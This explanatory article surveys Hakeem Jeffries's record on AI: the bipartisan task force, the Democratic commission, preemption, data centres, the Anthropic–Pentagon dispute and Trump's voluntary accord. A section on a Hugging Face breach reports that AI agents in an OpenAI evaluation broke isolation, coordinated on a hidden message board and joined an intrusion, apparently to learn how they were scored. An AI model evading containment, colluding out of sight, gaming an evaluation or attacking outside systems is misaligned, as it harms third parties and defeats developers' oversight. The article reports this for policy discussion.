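# Hakeem Jeffries on artificial intelligence: regulation, innovation and safeguards

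## Who is Hakeem Jeffries, and what has he set up in the House on AI?

Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat from Brooklyn, New York, has led his party in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. He is the minority leader because Republicans have held the majority throughout that time. On 18 November 2026, House Democrats nominated him for speaker of the Congress that opens on 3 January 2027. Solender (2026), in *House Democrats formally nominate Hakeem Jeffries for speaker*, reported that he won 251 of 262 votes in a secret ballot. The full House elects the speaker, with each member announcing a choice aloud, and Jeffries needs 218 votes. If he gets them, he will be the first Black speaker. His office already calls him speaker-designate, a title that carries no powers.

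A minority leader appoints his party's members to joint bodies such as task forces and sets the party's message, but he does not decide what the House votes on. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Jeffries held a press conference but could not schedule the votes himself. A minority can try to force a vote through a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, so some Republicans would have to sign. As speaker, Jeffries would control the schedule, but to turn a bill into law he would still need the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

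Jeffries's remarks on AI use a few terms that need explaining. A voluntary agreement is a commitment by AI companies that the law doesn't require them to keep; fifteen companies signed such commitments with the Biden White House in 2023. An executive order is a directive from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself make or repeal a statute. At an event covered in early 2024 by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, described the voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order as the first two of three steps. She said the order went as far as "what we can do under current law", and that the third step, new regulation, was up to Congress.

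Preemption is federal action that overrides state laws, in this case laws on AI. It became an issue because the states acted first. MeriTalk reported in December 2025 that 38 states had passed more than 100 AI laws in about a year, while no federal regulation covered the development and deployment of AI. Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to add preemption to larger bills. Trump then issued an executive order in December creating a unit to challenge state AI laws, and told officials to draft a recommendation for a federal framework. Office of Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), a reposted news report, quoted Jay Obernolte of California, a leading House Republican on AI, who took the order as a request for Congress "to help them on the preemption piece".

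### The bipartisan task force

There are two accounts of how Jeffries's first formal venture on AI, a joint task force, started. In June 2026 he told a CNBC conference of chief executives about "the task force that Kevin McCarthy and I first put together" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit*, 2026). McCarthy, a California Republican, was speaker from January to October 2023. But on 20 February 2024 the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that Johnson and Jeffries were establishing the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, published by Jeffries's office ten months later, gives the same month and the same two founders.

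In April 2023 McCarthy brought in two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, to brief members of both parties on AI. He told Fox News that he wanted members to gain knowledge "before we're doing any legislation". That August Fox News reported that McCarthy had set up the learning sessions with Jeffries. In September the two co-hosted a Congressional Hackathon, where lawmakers, staff and advocates discussed how AI might change Congress's own work (Roll Call, 2023).

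McCarthy also assembled an informal working group to bring AI bills to the floor. It was the closest thing to a task force in 2023, and Jeffries's role in it is unclear. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in the group, credited it to McCarthy at the event MeriTalk covered, and Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also attributes it to him.

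Beyer is the best source on this because he sat on both bodies and, as a Democrat, has no obvious reason to favour Johnson. In a spring 2024 interview with Federal News Network, *New Congressional task force looks to make sure it's not left behind*, he said that McCarthy "had talked about forming a task force, never happened". Then the House removed McCarthy, and Johnson and Jeffries appointed one. Jeffries's version is therefore right about the bipartisan effort, which he and McCarthy began, but imprecise about the task force, which he created with Johnson.

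Each leader appointed twelve members from the committees that deal with AI. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in the subject, was chair. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who calls himself a "recovering Computer Science major", was co-chair. Jeffries's other eleven appointees were Beyer; Anna Eshoo, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California; Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York; Bill Foster of Illinois; Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon; Haley Stevens of Michigan; Valerie Foushee of North Carolina; and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. Beyer said the two leaders had looked for people who had already shown an interest in AI, and that almost all of the 24 knew the subject fairly well.

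The task force was to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI while considering "guardrails", which is also Jeffries's usual word for legal limits meant to prevent harm. Johnson wanted Congress to consider which guardrails "may be needed", while Jeffries went slightly further and said that some "must be put in place". The task force was to produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. Beyer also hoped that "four or five or six foundational bills" would pass along the way.

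The members met 25 times, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). Beyer described early sessions at 9 a.m. on the days members flew home. The members heard from heads of the big technology companies and from photographers, illustrators, musicians and authors who feared that AI models would take their work and give it away.

The 273-page report came out on 17 December 2024. The law firm Steptoe counted 66 key findings and 85 recommendations in 15 areas. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, saw its focus as the global race for leadership in AI innovation. Two of its general principles are to promote AI innovation and to protect against AI risks and harms, and Jeffries has paired these aims in nearly every statement since.

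The gaps in the report matter at least as much as its findings for understanding Jeffries's later positions. The task force named no specific bills. Axios (2024) reported that disagreements over wording had come up and that naming bills had become counterproductive. Members of both parties agreed that Congress should reduce harms such as bias, but not on how. Obernolte was relaxed about this, saying, "We think we've got some runway to be able to work through those issues." Jeffries called the report "serious, sober and substantive" and hoped it would guide legislation. He now speaks of a bipartisan trajectory that others cut short. He is right that 24 members with very different views had signed up to a common document, but they had not agreed on a law, and it is unclear whether they would have done so with another year.

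### Why the task force ended

Johnson had appointed the task force for one Congress, which ended on 3 January 2025, so continuing it required a new decision from him. Talks about continuing it were already under way when the report came out. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that the talks were still going on and that he was pushing for something stronger, a select committee on AI. (The House sets up select committees for particular purposes, outside its standing committees.) He had met resistance. He said the existing committees felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away", but denied wanting to do so.

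By late May nothing had happened. Beyer told an audience at an event held by the publisher GovExec that Democrats and Republicans alike had been encouraging Johnson to appoint a second task force, "but he hasn't done it yet", as MeriTalk reported. Members had reintroduced the previous year's AI bills, and no committee had taken one up. Beyer was still hopeful at that point, and Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) has him calling the recommendations "a great running start". The second task force never came. (The news report that Lieu's office reposted in January 2026 still describes Obernolte and Lieu as its co-chairs, which is a mistake.)

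Jeffries's explanation has grown sharper. In December 2025 he said that "Republicans abandoned" the task force, according to Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). At the CNBC event six months later, he said he believed that House Republicans "were ordered to kill it" because Trump "wanted to dominate the issue" and thought AI "could be the new crypto for him".

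The evidence supports the December version. Johnson did not reappoint the task force, and according to Beyer, members of Johnson's own party were asking him to. Jeffries himself called the June version a belief, and in the remarks his office published, he offered no evidence that anyone gave an order. Obernolte's account requires no order, only committees protecting their territory, and it has some later support. In June 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

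Both explanations could be partly true, since a House speaker who preferred to leave AI to the White House would have found the committees' objections convenient. But Obernolte described the dispute as it happened, while Jeffries spoke about his opponents more than a year later, in an election year. The present evidence supports the turf dispute better than it supports an order from above, which is still a suspicion.

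### The Democratic commission

Jeffries had no joint body to appoint people to, so he set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which he announced on 9 December 2025. Two of its three co-chairs, Foushee and Lieu, were on the task force. Lieu is also vice chair of the caucus. The third co-chair, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, was not on the task force. He sits on the House Intelligence Committee and is the senior Democrat on its subcommittee for the National Security Agency and cyber matters.

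Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey are co-chairs ex officio, because Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the Science, Space and Technology Committee and Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce. Including them looks sensible given what happened to Obernolte, since two of the committees that would handle AI bills have a place in the commission from the start and so have less reason to treat it as a rival. Jeffries also promised "key roles" to Democrats who had served on the task force and invited the whole caucus to take part.

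The commission is a party body with no Republican members, and it cannot send a bill to the floor. Its original remit was only to meet throughout 2026 and "develop policy expertise" with the technology industry, other interested groups and the relevant committees. MeriTalk's report on the launch listed privacy, safety, job protections, civil rights and economic strength among the subjects the commission would examine. Lieu said its first meeting with Jeffries would be in the week of 8 January 2026.

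The commission's job grew over the year. It began by building expertise, and its launch announcement did not say that it would draw up a framework of its own. In June, Lieu told Roll Call that it would have "a framework to propose to Leader Jeffries" by the end of 2026, ready for a Democratic majority. In September, Jeffries told ABC that its purpose was to "present an aggressive framework" so that Congress could act. In his telling, it had become the place where House Democrats would work out their AI policy. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) quoted that interview while reporting on the campaign money that AI interests had spent in support of the commission's members.

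The commission has taken a public position on one major proposal, a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft in early June 2026, and the commission rejected it the same day. Its statement said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue, a view it attributed to many of the outside groups it had consulted. Obernolte had chaired the task force, and the commission's leader had been his co-chair. They had published their joint report within the previous eighteen months.

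A few days after that statement, Lieu said the commission "only speaks for itself", and not for the party leadership or the wider caucus. The framework is a proposal to Jeffries, and would not be his policy unless he adopted it.

At the CNBC event, Jeffries said Democrats would work hard to resume the bipartisan process in the next Congress. If he became speaker, he could appoint a new task force without waiting for Johnson, but he would need Republicans willing to serve on it.

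## How does he weigh AI's benefits against its harms, including for workers and in competition with China?

When Jeffries talks about AI, he usually names a potential benefit, most often in medicine, and then warns that "bad actors" could misuse the technology and that Congress has to prevent this. The phrase dates from the start of the bipartisan task force in February 2024. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* reported that Johnson and Jeffries said AI should benefit "everyday Americans" and that they wanted to stop "bad actors from exploiting" it.

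The table compares four later versions. The first is his statement, published by his office, on the task force's report. The second is his answer to a reporter, which Axios quoted. The third is from the release that Zoe Lofgren's office posted for the launch of the Democratic commission, and the fourth is his reply to the news site The Pavlovic Today later that week.

| Date | Benefit | Danger | Response |
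|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | "great promise" for Americans' lives | bad actors "exploiting this transformative technology" | "appropriate guardrails" |
| February 2025 | "health care and medical breakthroughs" | bad actors out for profit, or to "damage the American people" | "legislative guardrails" |
| 9 December 2025 | "breakthroughs in medicine and other fields" | bad actors "inflicting harm upon the American people" | Congress "must consider what policies are needed" |
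| Later that week | medicine, and education for young people in under-resourced places | "societal harm" if AI is "in the hands of bad actors" | "a thoughtful approach" |

Jeffries became more specific about AI's benefits over the year. He named none in December 2024, cited medicine by February 2025, and added education in December 2025. He was thinking of young people in "historically under-resourced parts of the country", so his point was about fairness as well as progress. Presumably students whose schools lack specialist teachers have more to gain from an AI tutor, though Jeffries did not say this.

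The danger Jeffries described hardly changed across the four versions. February's is the broadest, because it includes people who manipulate AI "to benefit their pocketbooks", which could mean a company as easily as a criminal. It is also the only one that mentions "legislative guardrails", though in December 2024 he had already hoped the task force's report would lead to "enlightened legislative action". In December 2025 he wanted Congress to "consider" policies, which sounds weaker. But these are remarks to the press, and small differences in wording probably don't reflect changes of policy.

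Jeffries wants both AI's benefits and guardrails against its dangers, but his formula does not rank them. For example, it does not indicate which he would put first if a safety test would keep a useful medical system off the market for a year.

It also leaves out harm that nobody intends. Bad actors use AI for harmful purposes, which researchers call misuse. But an AI system can also make a dangerous mistake, or pursue a goal its developers never meant to give it, while everyone using it means well. Congress can deal with misuse by punishing the user or making companies screen their customers, but those measures do little about a faulty system, which somebody has to test before release. Other Democrats used broader language at the commission's launch. Lofgren said that AI "carries with it risks", and Lieu wanted guardrails "to prevent significant harm".

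In September 2026, Jeffries went beyond the formula by calling for slower AI development, which makes little sense as a response to bad actors alone. The aim was to "ensure that AI is proceeding safely", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). His call followed a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

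Jeffries also sees a use for AI in politics. At the CNBC event in June 2026, he said Democrats should "embrace all of the technology, including AI" to reach voters before the November election. His office has spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025, according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). One of his staff also used Anthropic's Claude to build a program that searched lawmakers' posts and drafted attack lines for him. His office said this was a personal experiment that Jeffries did not know about, and that he never used the results.

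### Jobs and workers

Jeffries says little about workers in his main statements on AI. He mentioned jobs at the CNBC event while explaining why he thought Trump had misjudged the politics of AI. According to the remarks published by Jeffries's office, he said Americans had "dramatically turned against AI" because of data centres, "the job implications", and uncertainty about the consequences of such a fast-moving technology.

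This describes voters' worries. Jeffries did not predict that AI would destroy jobs, and he gave no numbers, occupations or dates. He also proposed nothing on layoffs or retraining.

The claim holds up fairly well as a description of public opinion. Mesa cites a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent were mainly excited. Gallup found that 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. These increases are steady more than dramatic. Opposition to data centres is stronger, with three in four voters telling NBC News on Election Day that they did not want one in their community. None of these surveys measured fear of losing work, so we cannot tell from them how much of the unease comes from the job implications Jeffries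 mentioned.

The polling also shows how a Democratic leader could benefit from raising these worries without forecasting AI's effect on employment, which economists dispute. More than half of the voters in the NBC survey said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and those voters preferred Democrats by 64 per cent to 34.

His pledges to organised labour are much firmer, but not specific to AI. In 2026 he spoke to the convention of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents health workers and public employees. The union's account, *Hakeem Jeffries*, reports that he promised Democrats in Congress would continue to defend union jobs and urged members to elect leaders who would protect the right to organise. He explained his support for unions through his family's experience. His parents were both public employees in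 New York City who joined the picket line when their union went on strike in 1967. Union health cover helped his brother survive a serious condition, union wages paid for a modest house in Brooklyn, and both sons finished college without debt.

The union's account does not mention AI. In a 2025 House floor speech, listed among his office's press releases, Jeffries supported the Protect America's Workforce Act, which would undo Trump's executive action ending collective bargaining for many federal employees. That bill is not about AI either. Stronger unions could bargain over how employers introduce AI, and a supporter might reasonably read his pledges that way, but this is an inference from his support for unions and doesn't amount to a policy on automation.

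His colleagues on the commission have been more direct about jobs. At its launch, Foushee promised to "safeguard jobs" and criticised the Trump administration for failing to protect workers from rapid technological change, while Gottheimer looked forward to "AI-fueled jobs". Jeffries said only that House Democrats would "uplift" Americans' health, safety and "economic well-being", which could cover both protecting existing jobs and creating new ones.

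### Data centres and household bills

Jeffries is more direct about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. At a press conference in April 2026 he said, "We have to protect the American ratepayer from some of the downsides" of data centres' rapid growth. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that buy power from a utility. When a utility builds power stations or transmission lines to supply a data centre, regulators can make the data centre pay for them or spread the cost across all customers. If the cost is spread, a family's bill can rise even if the family uses no more electricity.

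The Washington Times (2026) quoted the remark in a critical piece whose writer thought the left had turned to ratepayers because its climate warnings no longer persuaded people. That may be true of some Democrats, but it doesn't affect whether data centres push up bills. Jeffries also has an obvious reason to care about bills, since his main theme in 2026 was the cost of living. At the CNBC event he listed utilities among the costs Democrats wanted to bring down, alongside housing, health care and groceries.

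By early September he was also talking about water, saying that Americans "want some restraint" so that their electricity and water bills do not continue "to skyrocket". This again described what the public wants. But NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* reports that he also criticised two Republicans in competitive districts, David Valadao of California and Mike Lawler of New York, for voting to "unleash data centers on the American people". That criticism implies that he favours some kind of limit himself.

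Jeffries has not committed himself to a particular restraint on data centres. Some of his colleagues want a temporary ban on new construction. He told Politico in the summer of 2026 that this was "not a position that I've articulated at this moment", which leaves him free to adopt it later. When NOTUS asked for his policy, his office declined to comment. Other options could include a separate electricity tariff for data centres, a requirement that developers build their own power supply, or a cap on water use. These would affect the industry in very different ways, and a ratepayer could support any of them without wanting construction to stop.

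Jeffries usually describes the dangers of AI in terms of bad actors, which leaves out some harms that he evidently takes seriously, at least as political issues. Companies that build data centres mostly act lawfully, and higher bills are a side effect that requires no bad actor. The same is true when an employer replaces staff with software.

### American leadership and China

At the launch of the commission, Jeffries credited "the brilliance and ingenuity of the innovation community" with putting the United States in a position to lead the world in AI, and said it was important for American companies to "continue to thrive in this area". He did not mention China there or in his other remarks on AI quoted above. There is too little on record about chip exports and Chinese models to attribute a position to him on either.

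The people around him spoke more openly. In the same release, Lieu accused the Trump administration of "selling high-performance AI chips to China". Developers need these chips to train their most capable models, so restricting exports is one of the main ways the United States can slow Chinese competitors. Gottheimer spoke of staying ahead of "our global competitors". That same week, Trump cited China in arguing against state AI laws. When he signed his executive order, he said that China was unified because President Xi had the only vote, and that the United States had to be unified too.

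Lieu's criticism is not necessarily Jeffries's policy, even though Jeffries had just appointed him to lead the commission and the two statements appeared together. Jeffries may well agree with it, but his own wish for American companies to thrive does not settle whether they should sell chips to China, because the companies have conflicting interests. An American chip maker earns money from those sales, while an American AI developer may prefer that its Chinese rivals not have the chips. Jeffries would have to choose between them or explain why national security should override both.

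The omission matters more because Jeffries has called for slower development. Opponents of a slowdown commonly argue that it would let China catch up. Supporters can reply that the two governments should negotiate limits, or that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down for a while. Jeffries made neither argument in the remarks ABC News reported.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Jeffries defended both civil liberties and an American AI company, Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers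 whose products could endanger military systems.

Jeffries responded on 27 February in *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration's Attack on Civil Liberties* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026). He accused Trump and the Department of Defense of wanting to use AI "to spy on American citizens through mass surveillance". He said Anthropic had "courageously pushed back", called such surveillance "unacceptable" and committed House Democrats to protecting Americans' privacy.

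Jeffries's accusation goes further than the reported dispute, and he offered no evidence of a surveillance plan. The government's refusal to rule out a use does not show that it plans one, and the Pentagon may have objected to a supplier setting any conditions at all. He still had grounds for concern, because without the assurance the public would have to rely on existing privacy law and the government's restraint. He did not mention autonomous weapons, the other use Anthropic wanted to exclude.

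In the rest of the statement, Jeffries said that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were trying to punish Anthropic. He called this "anti-free enterprise behavior" by an administration that had been "bullying corporate America", and he urged business leaders to speak up, especially those whose money had helped put Trump in power. The statement's full title also calls the administration's conduct an attack on "American AI leadership". Leadership in this sense depends on American companies being able to operate without political pressure, which is close to his December wish that they thrive.

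The free-enterprise and privacy arguments support the same conclusion in this case because Anthropic's freedom to refuse the government's terms also protected the public. They would conflict if another company agreed to sell the Pentagon a surveillance system. The free-enterprise argument would support the sale, and anyone who wanted to stop it on privacy grounds would need a law. Jeffries did not propose one in the statement.

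Courts have since disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, which supports Jeffries's charge that the administration was punishing Anthropic. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Both rulings concern the designations, not surveillance, so it would still be up to Congress to set any new legal limit on surveillance with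 AI.

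## What rules does he want, and who should write them?

Jeffries wants Congress to write the rules for AI, and he has said so each time President Trump acted without it. He has said much less about what the rules should contain. Most of his remarks on regulation respond to something the White House had just done, so they are easiest to follow in chronological order.

### The executive order against state laws

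In late 2025 House Republicans tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act to give the federal government sole authority over AI. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members often attach proposals that might fail alone. The preemption language was dropped after objections from both parties. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote that preemption "takes away our sovereignty", and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, accused its backers of trying to slip it through without a discussion.

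Trump's December executive order placed an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws. According to The Pavlovic Today, the order also allowed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to consider withholding federal money from states that did not comply, and sought to regulate what it called "truthful outputs" from AI systems. Trump's case was mainly practical. He had said a month earlier that "you can't go through 50 states," and he thought a company should need only one approval.

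Jeffries answered that Trump "doesn't have the authority to do it" and that the order would be "struck down in court". The Pavlovic Today also asked him what would stop a later president from using the Justice Department against any state law he disliked. Jeffries replied that Trump had behaved "like a wannabe king from the very beginning". He wanted a thoughtful approach instead of "a my-way-or-the-highway executive order", but did not describe one.

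His legal claim was too broad, because a court could reject part of the order and still leave its litigation task force free to sue states. The task force is probably the safest part of the order, since a president can tell the Justice Department to bring lawsuits, and a court would then decide each case on the state law being challenged. Withholding money is more vulnerable because Congress decides how to spend federal funds and on what conditions. An agency would also need a statute giving it the power to regulate "truthful outputs".

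It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the order. Jeffries cited no ruling in the remarks his office published when he criticised Trump's next AI order in June 2026, though he would have had good reason to mention a favourable one.

In December, Jeffries objected to a president overriding state laws on his own, which leaves open whether he thinks Congress should override them. In his known remarks, he has neither opposed preemption as such, as DeSantis did, nor said he would accept it as part of a federal law. Obernolte, the leading House Republican on AI, said in January that everyone agreed there was "a federal lane and a state lane" and that the federal government had to define them first. Jeffries's spokesperson did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the news report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted.

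Any serious federal bill will have to settle whether states can add stricter rules. Congress can set a floor, which would let them, or a ceiling, which would not. For example, if Congress required the largest AI developers to undergo a safety audit every year, California could require one every three months under a floor but not under a ceiling. A person who supports strong national rules could reasonably choose either.

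### The June 2026 order and the demand for a statute

Under Trump's order of 2 June 2026, developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their AI models. At the CNBC event the same day, Jeffries dismissed the order as "incomplete" and "voluntary". He predicted that it would "have no credibility with the American people" and said the matter was going to be "a congressional thing", according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries.

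"Voluntary" was accurate. "Incomplete" came to look more accurate, because four months later the administration still had not released the regulatory framework that formed part of the order. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported in October that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials asking how much the industry had influenced the framework. Jeffries offered no evidence for his prediction about credibility, though polls on AI were moving in the direction he described.

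Jeffries wanted Congress to pass legislation that would be "bipartisan and thoughtful and as comprehensive as possible". These aims conflict, because a comprehensive bill would presumably have to cover dangerous capabilities, privacy, discrimination, liability and the role of the states, and each subject would give some members a reason to vote no. The bipartisan task force had already met this problem in 2024, when its members agreed on dozens of recommendations but not on bills. A narrow bill, such as one that only made early access compulsory, would be easier to pass but would leave out most of the harms that Democrats talk about.

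Jeffries did not say which of the two he would give up first. But he said Democrats would return to the bipartisan process in the next Congress, which suggests that in June he was prepared to wait.

### "Slow down the pace of development"

By September, Jeffries was no longer prepared to wait. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's claim that AI's own developers fear extinction by the end of the decade has some support. The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. This is one researcher's estimate, and it covers a longer period than Coxon's claim.

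On 13 September Jeffries told ABC's *This Week* that lawmakers should "take decisive action now" to "slow down the pace of development". He added that the chief executives had "recently acknowledged" this need, according to ABC News. Action on AI would be a "high priority" when House Democrats met two days later.

Jeffries's appeal to the chief executives was shrewd, because a politician who calls for slower technology can be accused of not understanding it, and the executives plainly did understand it. But an executive who wants to slow down may mean that all companies should do so together, or that each should pause when its own tests look bad. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the second kind later that month, when he told CNBC that his company's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. If companies' own pauses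 were enough, no law would be needed. Jeffries evidently thought they were not, so he needed to say what the government should add.

Congress could slow AI development by requiring a licence before a company trains a model above a certain size, making the company wait until outside testers have finished, or limiting the computing power that companies may use. A licence would probably hold up only a few large developers, while a limit on computing power could also affect universities and cloud companies. Jeffries did not choose among these options or set a date or condition for ending the slowdown.

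### The Hugging Face breach

On 17 September Jeffries joined two other House Democratic leaders, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, in pressing for votes on AI before the recess. Stan reported that at the event he described a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intruders were AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

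METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the episode. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

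At the end of September, Jeffries said that agents had operated outside the limits set by their companies and had gone undetected, according to a paraphrase in *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety* (Prior, 2026). The paraphrase is a poor basis for judging his exact words. METR's findings clearly support the claim that agents operated outside their limits, since they were supposed to be isolated and were not. The claim that they went undetected is plausible. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the intrusion to May, about two months before the break-in, so nobody stopped it in time, but someone may have noticed some of it.

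The breach was a better argument for regulation than the "bad actors" Jeffries usually warns about, because no criminal or foreign government told the agents to attack. It also makes the choice of rule harder, because the agents were taking part in a company's own evaluation, and a law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have prevented the breach. To prevent a similar one, Congress would have to regulate what developers do inside their laboratories, including how they isolate and monitor models under test. Jeffries has not said whether he wants Congress to do that.

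California sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for Congress to act, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A federal preemption law could make such suits harder to bring, depending on its wording, so Jeffries has a practical reason to be careful about what he trades away.

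### The voluntary agreement

Trump responded to the alarm of September with an industry accord, which he signed on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check that the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report, that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

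Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

Jeffries told reporters outside the Capitol that the agreement was "entirely unenforceable" and let the industry "police itself". He thought this was the wrong response to dangers that industry leaders themselves were pointing out. He said of the Republicans, "They want no regulation", and called that "the height of irresponsibility". He also wanted Congress to act in the current session. These quotations come from Prior's article, not an official transcript, but they match what he had said about the June order.

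He was mostly right about enforcement. No law requires the companies to hire the auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. "Entirely" may be slightly too strong, because a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them could in principle face a claim that it had misled investors or customers. But that claim would punish the false statement rather than the skipped audits, and a company could avoid it by announcing that it was leaving the accord.

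"They want no regulation" is harder to defend as a description of the document. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). A supporter could add that the companies can start audits now, while Congress might take years to write a law. That is a fair argument for the accord, but it isn't a reason for Congress not to work on a law in the meantime.

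Jeffries's charge was, however, largely accurate about Trump. On the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. He said he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He described AI as a race with China that one side would win and the other would lose, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Johnson attended the White House meeting and, as Prior reports, shared Trump's view that the industry should lead in setting limits.

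The competitiveness argument is serious against a long pause but much weaker against compulsory audits, which need not take long and which the largest American developers had just agreed to undergo anyway. Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot", which makes it harder to argue that the country has no time for a few weeks of testing. The American and Chinese governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, so some cooperation was evidently possible, even if Trump said he saw little reason for it. In his reported answer, Jeffries spoke of danger and irresponsibility and made none of these points.

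He and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also pressed the administration to explain how it planned to respond to threats from AI and what any regulation might look like. The request was modest, and reasonable while the framework under the June order remained unpublished. But they were asking the White House for more detail than Jeffries himself had yet given.

### Urgency without a bill

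After the ABC interview, Benson (2026) objected in *Jeffries demands Congress rush to regulate AI* that Jeffries had not named "a single piece of legislation" or any concrete regulatory step. The article appeared on American Almanac, a site hostile to Jeffries.

The objection is correct. Jeffries did not endorse any AI bill by name in the interview, at the CNBC event, in his reported attack on the voluntary agreement or in his other known statements on AI. The concrete steps he has backed are procedural: a bipartisan task force, a Democratic commission, a framework for that commission to write, and votes on AI safeguards before the recess. On substance, he has endorsed aims such as slower development, privacy from government surveillance and protection for electricity customers, but these don't specify what a company would have to do.

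A party leader has decent reasons to hold back. Committees write bills, and a leader who picks one early may offend the members whose bills he passed over. The commission was also due to give Jeffries its framework by the end of the year, and Republican leaders were not going to bring a bill to the floor for him. On 2 September, before Coxon's warning, Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026) reported that any action that month would probably be limited to must-pass bills, like the annual defence bill.

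Those reasons were stronger in June than in September. By then he was asking for votes within days, and the House cannot vote on an aim without a bill. His colleagues had texts he could have used, as Lori Trahan said at the time: "We have legislative proposals ready." Jeffries could have named one as a starting point without promising to support every line, which would have made his demand harder to dismiss.

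### The new Congress

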